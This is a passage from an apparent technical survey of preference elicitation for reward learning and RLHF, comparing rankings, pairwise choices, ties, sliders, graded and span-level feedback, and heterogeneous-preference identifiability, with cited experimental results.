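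The implied pairs are not independent. If a person ranks three flats A, B, C, the answers "A over B" and "B over C" already determine "A over C". Three independent answers could combine in eight ways, but only six of these are rankings. The other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With the utilities of 2, 1 and 0 used above, a model that treated the pairs as independent would give the two cycles a combined probability of 13%.

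Implied pairs still lead to the right utilities with enough data, because each pair taken alone has the correct Bradley–Terry probability. But a learner that counts them as separate answers will be overconfident, because the ten pairs from one ranking of five flats contain less information than ten separate comparisons, and a careless ranking can produce several wrong pairs at once.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two methods mathematically. They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Both methods converge to the true weights, but given the same rankings and enough data, the joint likelihood's estimates vary less from sample to sample.

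The result is less clear for small amounts of data. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the joint likelihood gets worse as rankings get longer, because the bound on squared error contains a factor of K⁴. Their guarantee for implied pairs has no such factor. They think the difference comes from a loose proof rather than a weakness of the joint likelihood, and they restrict their analysis to small K because people find it hard to compare many items. Lee and colleagues' later guarantee does improve with longer rankings, but *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports that they also found that a method based on implied pairs can run faster and perform better in practice.

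### Experiments with rankings from AI models

Two recent studies compared these methods using answers from AI models, so they tested how well a learner uses a ranking, but not how well people can produce one.

Katkuri and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, judged the arm's progress. In each round of training, the researchers picked random images from the robot's attempts and asked the model to rank them. They tried sets of three, four and five images and trained on the rankings with both methods. For comparison, they also asked the model to choose between pairs of images. Every method in the table used 728 queries per run. The success rates are averaged over five runs of 20 test attempts each.

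| Query and training method | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rank three, joint likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rank three, implied pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank four, joint likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rank four, implied pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank five, joint likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rank five, implied pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

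The joint likelihood had no reliable advantage over implied pairs, which had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. The largest difference, 26% against 7% for ranking five images of the button task, favoured the joint likelihood. This difference was barely significant on its own (p = 0.045), and not significant after the researchers corrected for the nine comparisons (p = 0.405).

Katkuri and colleagues conclude that rankings are competitive with pairwise comparisons, because in each task at least one ranking size did about as well as the alternatives or better. But choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours rankings. In the drawer task, ranking five images did no better than a single comparison, even though it implies ten pairs. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, so the study could have missed a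 substantial difference in either direction.

When the researchers cut the number of three-image rankings in the drawer task to a quarter, average success fell to 49% with the joint likelihood and 55% with implied pairs. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to 85% with the joint likelihood and 100% with implied pairs, so a few rankings were sometimes enough to learn the task, but not reliably.

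Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to fit pairwise preferences without first training a separate reward model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO to best-of-k choices and top-m rankings. To test this, Tang and Feng generated several responses to each prompt, judged them with an existing reward model, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, directly on the judgements.

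They also tried another model of how people choose, Mallows-RMJ, which uses only the order of the options' utilities and ignores the distances between them. The best option is the most likely choice, and each step down the order multiplies the probability by the same number, φ. If φ is 0.5, the chances of choosing the best, middle and worst of three options are 57%, 29% and 14%.

GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of stronger models on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2 and the 500 technical problems in Arena-Hard. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's answer. The middle column adjusts the AlpacaEval results for answer length.

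| Training data and choice model | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Pairs, Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Pairs implied by top-two rankings, Bradley–Terry | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Best choice, Plackett–Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Top two, Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Pairs, Mallows-RMJ | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
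| Best of five, Mallows-RMJ | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two of five, Mallows-RMJ | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| Top four of five, Mallows-RMJ | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer answers improve training when the choice model suits them. The best AlpacaEval result came from top-two rankings, but the choice model mattered more than the type of query. With pairs, replacing Bradley–Terry with Mallows-RMJ raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 percentage points. Moving from pairs to top-two rankings under Mallows-RMJ added another 4.3 points. Under Plackett–Luce, top-two rankings did no better than picking only the best option.

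Some of the gains may also come from longer answers. Training on best choices with Plackett–Luce beat ordinary DPO by almost 8 points on AlpacaEval, but adjusting for length removes the difference.

Training on implied pairs did worse than training on ordinary pairs, even though it used more of each ranking. Zhu and colleagues' theory doesn't predict this, but it assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and rankings based on a reward model's scores need not. In Katkuri and colleagues' robot tasks, implied pairs did about as well as the joint likelihood, so the better method may depend on where the rankings come from and how the learner uses them.

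Ranking the top four of five responses, which is equivalent to a full ranking, was no better overall than ranking the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that the weaker responses are harder to rank, which may add noise. They also mention the burden on annotators, but their experiment couldn't measure this because no person ranked the responses.

### When an extra option changes the odds

Under the Plackett–Luce model, adding an option to a set never changes the relative odds of choosing the others. If a person is twice as likely to choose A as B from a pair, they are also twice as likely to choose A as B from a set of ten. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms rely on it to treat a choice from a large set as evidence about pairs.

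*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail. In its example, a chatbot has to guess people's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If 60% of people prefer cats and 40% prefer dogs, "cat" beats "dog" by 60% to 40% in a pairwise comparison. When all three answers appear together, the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", which mean the same thing, so each gets 30% of the choices and "dog" wins with 40%. A learner that fits the Plackett–Luce model to these choices gives "dog" the highest utility even though most people prefer cats, and more data of this kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

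Xu and colleagues reproduced the problem with real language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. The researchers then trained a reward model on 800 of these choices, each between a GPT-3.5 answer and a GPT-4 answer. The reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs.

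They repeated the experiment with 800 choices, each among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were now split three ways, so each GPT-4 answer got about 23% while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The reward model learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, and its accuracy on new pairs fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

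The problem gets worse when a language model already produces mostly good answers, because the good ones then compete with each other. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for when this reverses the result, assuming two groups of people who each like a different kind of answer. If 80% of the model's answers are the kind the majority likes, training on choices from four answers will favour the minority's kind whenever the majority makes up less than about 66% of people. Training on choices between two answers always favours the majority's kind.

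A full ranking avoids the reversal in the pet example. Cat lovers put both "cat" and "feline" above "dog", and dog lovers put "dog" first, so 60% of the rankings place "cat" above "dog". Implied pairs recover this 60% exactly. The joint likelihood also ranks the answers correctly, but it overestimates the share who prefer "cat" to "dog" at 67%, because it assumes that an extra option doesn't change the odds between the others. Implied pairs are therefore more accurate here, although the joint likelihood is more efficient when the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Rankings can also help a learner tell groups such as cat lovers and dog lovers apart.

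Another solution is to change the model of noise. Plackett–Luce gives every option an independent random error, but someone in the mood for a cat will like both "cat" and "feline" more. The multinomial probit model allows the errors of similar options to rise and fall together, but Saha and Gopalan note that it has no simple formula for the probability of each choice. A designer who wants to keep the simpler model can leave near-duplicates out of the set, for example by showing only one of two almost identical flats in the same building.

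## Adding ties, strength and reasons to a comparison

Someone comparing two flats often knows more than which one is better. They may find the flats about equally good, find one far better, or base their choice on the noisy road outside one of them. A designer can collect this information without showing more options by letting people report ties, strength of preference and reasons.

An "about equal" answer, or tie, lets the person say that neither option is clearly better. In a graded answer, the person also says how strong the preference is, either in words such as "slightly better" and "much better" or with a slider. They can also give a reason for their choice, for example by marking the sentence that spoiled a chatbot's reply. Allowing ties raises the maximum information in an answer from 1 bit to 1.6, and a slider with 21 positions raises it to 4.4. However, some of that information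 may reflect how the person uses the scale rather than what they want.

### How a tie enters the model

The plain Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a correction that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people fail to notice small differences. In their model, a person's impression of the gap between A and B is the true gap plus random noise. The person chooses A if the impression is above a threshold α, chooses B if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie:

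P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B) − α)))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability of choosing B, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When α = 0, there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Chen and colleagues assume that equally good options tie half the time. That requires a threshold of α = ln 3, or about 1.1, because the chance of choosing each option is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The table shows what this threshold implies for larger gaps.

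| u(A) − u(B) | Chooses A | Calls a tie | Chooses B | Chooses A if ties are not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 88% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 95% |

A tie is evidence about the size of the gap between two options, which a single forced choice may not provide. Suppose a program assigns a 50% probability to two flats being equally good and 50% to one being ahead by 3, with either flat equally likely to be the better one. If the person must choose, each flat is equally likely to win under both hypotheses, so the answer leaves the probability that the flats are equal at 50%. If ties are allowed and the person calls one, that probability rises to 81%. If the person picks a flat instead, it falls to 36%, so a decisive answer also reveals more when a tie was available.

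These figures depend on the threshold, and people differ in how readily they call a tie, as the study of aesthetic judgements found. The model also treats every tie as a sign of a small gap, though a person may call a tie because each option better serves a different one of their values.

Forcing a winner can teach a system something false. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a popular set of training data. Two replies correctly state that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5, but the data set lists one as the winner. The replies differ only in formatting and the order of the facts, so ordinary DPO would train a language model to prefer the winner's formatting and order. Guo and colleagues' version of DPO uses the same threshold as Rao and Kupper. When two replies are tied, the update moves them back towards equality if the model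 in training favours one, and changes nothing if it favours neither.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs to the training data. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When ordinary DPO treated the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner, the model translated worse than one trained only on clear pairs. Versions of DPO that treated these pairs as ties avoided the drop. Because the ties came from automatic scores, the experiment didn't test whether ties reported by people are as useful.

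A simpler method is to count a tie as half a win for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prefer this because a threshold is one more number to tune, and a finer scale would need several thresholds. They also argue that a reward model only has to capture which replies people like, so it doesn't have to predict ties.

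The experiments used two small language models and 32,768 simulated answers. When a quarter of the answers were ties, one model's accuracy on a separate benchmark was 84.9%, compared with 83.2% without ties. The other model's accuracy barely changed (76.7% with ties and 76.6% without). When all the answers were ties, accuracy fell below 50% for both models, because a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every reply the same score.

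### Sliders compared with ties

Bıyık's thesis explains that, if people never made mistakes, a slider answer could narrow down their utility weights more than a plain choice. A plain choice of A rules out every set of weights that puts B ahead. A slider position also fixes the size of the utility gap between A and B, as a fraction of the gap at which that person would push the slider all the way. With two weights, a plain choice leaves a region of possible weights, while a slider position between the two ends leaves only a line. The program treats the gap at which the slider reaches its end as another unknown, so it can learn that a cautious person's small movements stand for large differences. Bıyık proves that the worst-case error is never larger with mistake-free slider answers than with plain choices on the same pairs.

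Because real answers are noisy, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared a slider with a three-answer format that included "about equal". In two studies, participants watched pairs of videos of a robot serving a drink. The movements differed in the drink served, the speed and height of the arm, the position of a pan, and whether the drink passed over the pan. Participants each gave 10 answers in each format. The program picked the pairs at random in the first study and by greatest information gain in the second.

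The researchers scored each learned utility function by how well it predicted 10 further slider answers. Participants rated the robot's final movement and both answer formats from 1 to 5.

| Average result | Slider, random pairs (18 people) | "About equal", random pairs (18 people) | Slider, information gain (14 people) | "About equal", information gain (14 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score (closer to zero is better) | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
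| Final movement fits preferences | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The slider led to significantly better predictions in both studies (p < 0.001), but participants found it harder to use (p < 0.01). They didn't find it significantly more expressive, even though it offered 21 positions instead of three answers.

A test using only slider answers might favour a program trained on sliders. Wilde and colleagues therefore repeated the first study's analysis with an equal mix of slider and three-answer questions, and the slider still did better (p < 0.05).

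The ratings of the final movement didn't differ significantly either. Wilde and colleagues suspect that 10 answers in either format were enough to find a movement people liked. If so, the slider's advantage is that it better predicts how people compare the other movements. That matters if the best movement is unavailable, but it is a smaller benefit than you would expect from the prediction scores alone.

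### When ignoring the grades gives a better ranking

Wilde and colleagues' program learned how each person used the slider. A simpler approach is to give each grade a number and add up the numbers. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proves that this counting method can produce a worse ranking than ignoring the grades.

Suppose many people compare flats A and B. "A is slightly better" counts as 1, "A is much better" counts as 3, and the same answers in favour of B count as −1 and −3. The program ranks A first if the total is positive. A binary version counts every answer as 1 or −1.

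In Xu and colleagues' model, the gap in utility affects which flat a person chooses but not how strongly they say they prefer it. Someone who picks the worse flat is as likely to call it "much better" as someone who picks the better one. The grade therefore contains no information about which flat is better, but it still changes the total, so a few emphatic mistakes can outweigh a larger number of mild correct answers.

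If 60% of people choose A and both grades are equally common, the average graded answer is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the average binary answer is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Grading doubles the average but more than doubles the noise, so it needs 26% more answers to be as reliable. With 101 answers, B comes first about 3.4% of the time on the graded total and about 2% of the time on the binary total.

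Grades reduce the number of answers needed if they depend on the gap in utility between the options. Suppose 70% of those who choose A call it "much better", but only 30% of those who choose B do. The binary version then needs more than three times as many answers as the graded one. Xu and colleagues' result therefore applies to people whose grades don't track their utilities. Whether real people's grades track their utilities is an empirical question.

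The harm also arises only because the counting method takes the grades' numbers at face value. If a learner fitted Xu and colleagues' model by maximum likelihood instead, the grades would cancel out, leaving the same estimate as the binary answers. The potential harm grows with the number of levels. For two nearly equal options, Xu and colleagues' formulas imply that adding up grades takes at most 12.5% more answers than counting binary ones on a scale from 1 to 2, but can take about three times as many on a scale from 1 to 10.

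The proof does not cover ties, and it guarantees an advantage only once there are enough answers. In simulations with two items, the graded totals did better until the number of answers passed a threshold. This threshold was lower when the gap between the items was larger.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on film ratings from the website MovieLens. They turned each user's star ratings into comparisons, so 5 stars for one film and 2 for another became a preference of strength 3. For each pair of films, they used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film people preferred and tried to predict the rest. Ignoring the strengths gave significantly more accurate predictions.

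This is weaker evidence about graded comparisons than it seems, because nobody on MovieLens said how much they preferred one film to another. The test also measured only how well each method predicted which film each remaining user preferred, and a majority vote is well suited to that. But the result fits with differences in how people use rating scales. When a program adds up strengths, users who give extreme ratings have more influence than users who stay near the middle.

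Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a different assumption. They score each answer from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better) and assume that the average score equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, plain choices have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. If ties count as 0.5, and 60% of people choose A while 40% call a tie, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06, because ties replace some of the all-or-nothing answers. They prove that under this assumption, graded answers never make a reward model more prone to fitting noise than binary answers do.

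They tested this by training small reward models on answers simulated from a larger one. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark.

| Possible answers | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. The simulation generated answers that satisfy the assumption, so it shows what graded answers can add when people use the scale as intended, but not whether people use it that way. To bring real answers closer to the assumption, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what each grade means, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that reply. They didn't test these instructions on people.

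### Marking what is wrong with an answer

Two chatbot replies may differ in accuracy, length, tone and many other attributes. A choice between them, even a graded one, doesn't show which difference mattered. A swap query solves this by changing only one attribute. A person can also point to the part they disliked.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues asked four annotators to compare pairs of long replies to difficult questions about documents. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better reply. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per reply.

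The language model that wrote the replies then revised them, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each revision formed a training pair with the version before it, with the newer version as the winner. These pairs resemble swap queries because the two versions differ mainly in one passage.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of replies, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice, and produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. But 9.4 of those pairs were synthetic, since a person had criticised the original passage but nobody had compared it with the revision. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs, and acknowledge that a half-revised reply may be worse than the original because its style or aims have become inconsistent.

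The small relative increase in time also depends on the task. Annotators spent about seven minutes on a plain choice because they had to read a hard question and two long replies, so another 36 seconds made little difference. Christiano and colleagues' participants compared video clips in a few seconds, so an extra 36 seconds would have made each answer take about ten times as long.

To test whether the pairs were useful, CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different sets of them. Human judges then compared the trained models' replies to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings.

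| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices between two replies | 277 | 1465 |
| Original reply and reply with the first disliked passage revised | 277 | 1525 |
| Original reply and fully revised reply | 277 | 1612 |
| Sample of the step-by-step revisions | 277 | 1620 |
| All step-by-step revisions | 1,303 | 1634 |

Training on all the revisions gave a significantly better model than training on plain choices, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 247 points. Using almost five times as many revisions added only 14 points, which was not significant. The improvement therefore came mainly from the content of the pairs rather than their number.

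Annotators agreed moderately on which reply was better, but hardly at all on exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that someone who leaves a passage unmarked may still agree with another person's criticism of it. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a passage is good, and their method avoids relying on it by revising only passages that someone disliked.

### Deciding whether to use the extra detail

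Ties, strength grades and reasons add signal when they vary with what the person wants and the learner can interpret them, but they add noise when they mostly reflect the person's habits and the learner treats those habits as preferences. To check which is happening, a designer can hold out some plain choices and test whether a learner that uses the grades predicts those choices better than one trained without the grades.

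A designer who collects grades can merge them, drop some or reduce them to plain choices later, but can't recover a strength that nobody recorded. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models asked annotators for four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences. Grading takes more effort from annotators, so an "about equal" button is a sensible first addition. Wilde and colleagues' participants found the button easier than a slider, and in Liu and colleagues' simulations it provided most of the benefit of a five-point scale.

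## What pairwise answers cannot reveal

Ordinary pairwise comparisons reveal how a person trades one attribute against another, which even perfect answers to swap queries do not. But they have limits when a program pools answers from people with different tastes or makes people choose when they have no preference, and collecting more comparisons doesn't always help.

### Two towns with the same percentages

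Suppose a letting agency asks people in two towns to compare flats A, B and C. Everyone has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake. In the first town, half the people rank the flats A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the second, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

| Result | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A over B | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A over C | 50% | 50% |
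| Choose B over C | 50% | 50% |
| Choose A from all three | 50% | 50% |
| Choose B from all three | 0% | 50% |
| Choose C from all three | 50% | 0% |

People in both towns split evenly on every pair of flats, so the agency can't distinguish the towns from pairwise percentages, even if millions of people answer. To offer everyone their favourite, it needs flats A and C in the first town and flats A and B in the second. Asking each person a single best-of-three question is enough to find this out.

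Pairwise answers supply too few numbers to determine what share of a town holds each ranking. Three flats can be ranked in six ways, so describing the town takes five percentages (the sixth follows from the rest), but the three pairs supply only three percentages. Rankings of three flats at a time have the same problem when there are more than three flats. Four flats have 24 possible rankings, which take 23 percentages to describe, while rankings of every set of three supply at most 14 independent percentages.

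The agency could also solve the problem by recording who gave each answer, because three pairwise answers from the same person reveal that person's whole ranking. The problem is therefore greatest when answers are anonymous or each person gives only one or two, which is common in data for language models.

### Recovering the mix of tastes

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) ask when a developer can recover the full distribution of tastes from one answer per person. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that differ between people, and that choices follow the Plackett–Luce model.

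Pairwise answers cannot always show how preferences differ across a population. Suppose half the people have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If the first group chooses reply A with probability p, the second chooses it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50% for every pair. The data would look the same whether users were split evenly between loving and hating jokes or between loving and hating long replies. In general, pairwise answers reveal only how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold its opposite. This ambiguity can't arise if, for example, everyone prefers a lower rent.

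A third option can distinguish people who disagree about jokes from people who don't care about them. Suppose three replies contain no jokes, one joke and two jokes, and each joke adds 2 to the utility of people who like jokes and subtracts 2 for people who don't. Those who like jokes choose the three replies 2%, 12% and 87% of the time, and the others choose them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the replies get 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices. If nobody cared about jokes, each reply would get 33%.

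Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that economists proved in 2012. With unlimited people and one choice from each, only one distribution of weights fits the data if:

- each query shows at least three options
- the options' features vary freely in every direction around zero
- the options people see don't depend on their tastes
- the distribution of weights has finite moments (averages of powers of the weights' size) that don't grow too fast, which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions

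Yes-or-no attributes break the second condition because they don't vary freely, so the theorem doesn't cover flats that differ only in whether they have a balcony or a parking space. A website that shows people items suited to their known tastes breaks the third condition. The theorem also relies on the Plackett–Luce model, which fails when two options are near-duplicates, like "cat" and "feline" in the pet example.

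The paper proves that pairs work if each person answers enough of them, although its subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". A person whose preferences are described by five weights must judge at least five suitably different pairs, and the learner must know how often the person would choose each option in a pair. This is realistic for a few attributes, but a reward model for a chatbot may have thousands of features.

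To test the theory, the researchers simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three short phrases. The learning method alternated between estimating each person's type and training a language model for each type. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a large amount of data labelled with the true types.

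| Choices predicted correctly | Pairs | Sets of three | True types known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First personality (30% of people) | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite (30%) | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third personality (40%) | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Sets of three helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models still did much worse than those trained with the true types. A choice from three options also gives more information than a choice from two, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information rather than from resolving the ambiguity.

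Pairwise answers reveal more when the population is simpler. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that if there are only two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, pairwise percentages almost always determine both groups' utilities. The exceptions, such as two groups of equal size with opposite tastes, make up a vanishingly small share of all possibilities. Part of the reason is that the percentages can outnumber the unknowns. For example, ten flats supply 45 pairwise percentages, while two groups judging them have 19 unknowns (nine utility gaps each, plus the size of one group).

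Identifying more groups requires longer rankings. According to *MoPLEx* (2026), a mixture of k Plackett–Luce groups is not identifiable from rankings of m options when m is 2k − 1 or less. Three groups would need rankings of at least six options to rule out every ambiguous case. In a synthetic experiment with three or four groups, a method that used only pairs identified the groups no better than random guessing. This is consistent with the theorem about choices from three options, which relies on extra information from features that vary across many queries.

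### Why one answer per person can't reveal average utility

A developer who has to release one chatbot for everyone may not need the full distribution of tastes, and a natural goal is the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that one comparison per person is not enough to reach that goal either. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which represents how consistently people choose. If β is 5, a person facing the largest possible gap picks the better option 99.3% of the time.

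Their proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. Suppose there are 100 flats, and about 20% of people give flat A a utility of 1 and every other flat 0. The remaining 80% give flat A 0 and every other flat 0.1. When β is 5, the first group chooses A over another flat 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other flats also split evenly, because everyone finds those flats equally good.

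All the pairwise percentages are 50%, so a method that uses only pairwise answers can find flat A only by luck. But A's average utility is 0.20, while every other flat's is 0.08, so a program that picks at random will usually get only 40% of A's average utility.

The Bradley–Terry curve causes this by flattening as the gap grows. A gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better flat to 12 percentage points above 50%. A gap of 1, ten times as large, raises it to only 49 points above 50%. Strong preferences therefore count for too little in the percentages.

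Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. If each person answers questions about two or more different pairs, the same limit applies to any method that avoids options that lose to every other option in a majority vote. Most sensible methods, including standard RLHF, avoid them.

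A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of replies that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any alternative. When β is 5, it guarantees about 40% of the best possible average utility. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees, and their distortion can grow exponentially with β when they also have to keep the new model close to the original, as developers usually require. Much of the possible loss therefore comes from how a developer uses the comparisons.

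*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options. A third of users love long summaries (utility 4), find medium ones acceptable (1) and get nothing from short ones (0). Another third have the opposite tastes. The last third give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. Yet the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO favours it.

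Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Pairwise answers show which of two options more people choose, and that is enough for a developer who wants the option that wins these comparisons. Averaging utility also assumes that utilities can be compared across people, so that one person's strong preference can outweigh several weak ones, and not everyone accepts that assumption.

### Asking the same person again

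Shirali and colleagues show that a second answer from each person is enough to partly correct DPO's objective. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers it takes to rank options correctly by average utility when each person judges the same pair several times for the same task.

Let p be the probability that a particular person chooses A over B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that person's utility gap is (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)). One answer from each of many people reveals the average of p, but the average utility gap also depends on how p varies between people. If each person answers twice, the share who choose A both times reveals the average of p². Three answers reveal the average of p³, and so on. The utility gap can be written as an infinite series of such powers:

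u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + ...]

Each extra repetition therefore supplies one more term. The later terms shrink quickly, so a program can stop after a limited number and still rank the options correctly. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, the number of repetitions needed per person grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this.

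A more obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap, clip the estimate to the possible range and average the results. This needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions. When someone's true gap is 1, the maximum, any error in the clipped estimate makes it too low, and adding more people doesn't remove this bias.

The constants matter as well as the growth rate. When β is 1, the paper's error bound guarantees a correct ranking with about 12 repetitions for a Δ of 0.1, and about 18 for a Δ of 0.01. When β is 5, the same bound requires about 380 repetitions for a Δ of 0.1. Fewer might be enough, but the guarantee requires many repetitions because very consistent answers reveal little about the size of a person's utility gaps.

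A randomised method reduces the average effort. The program draws a random, usually small, number of repetitions for each person and gives later terms extra weight to make up for people who stopped early. A few people may still have to answer many times, but the average number per person stays constant as Δ shrinks. In one set of simulations, it ranged from 1 to 2.24.

All of this assumes that the program knows β and that a person's repeated answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, which makes a weak preference look strong. Existing data sets also contain few repetitions. A January 2024 data set from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Those votes were for different prompts.

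### What an even split means

Repeated answers also help explain why people split 50/50 between two replies. The people might disagree with each other, choose inconsistently or have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, studied which of these explanations a developer can rule out without assuming a Bradley–Terry model or any other rule linking utility to choice.

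They describe the answers to each query with three quantities:

- μ, the overall direction: the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B
- τ, stable disagreement: how much people's average answers vary from person to person, where A counts as 1, B as −1 and no preference as 0
- α, hidden indecision: the share of answers in which the person has no strict preference

In their model, a person without a preference who has to choose tosses a fair coin. Three very different populations can then produce the same even split:

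| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People say they can't choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A on some occasions and B on others, at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. α and τ can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if 70% of people choose A, μ is 0.4, and anywhere from 0% to 60% of the answers could be coin tosses.

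A developer can measure τ by asking the same person the same question twice. τ is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. For example, if 70% choose A, two random people disagree 42% of the time. If people change their answer 30% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.42 − 0.30) = 0.24. Adding a "can't choose" button lets the developer measure α. Both additions are needed to measure all three quantities.

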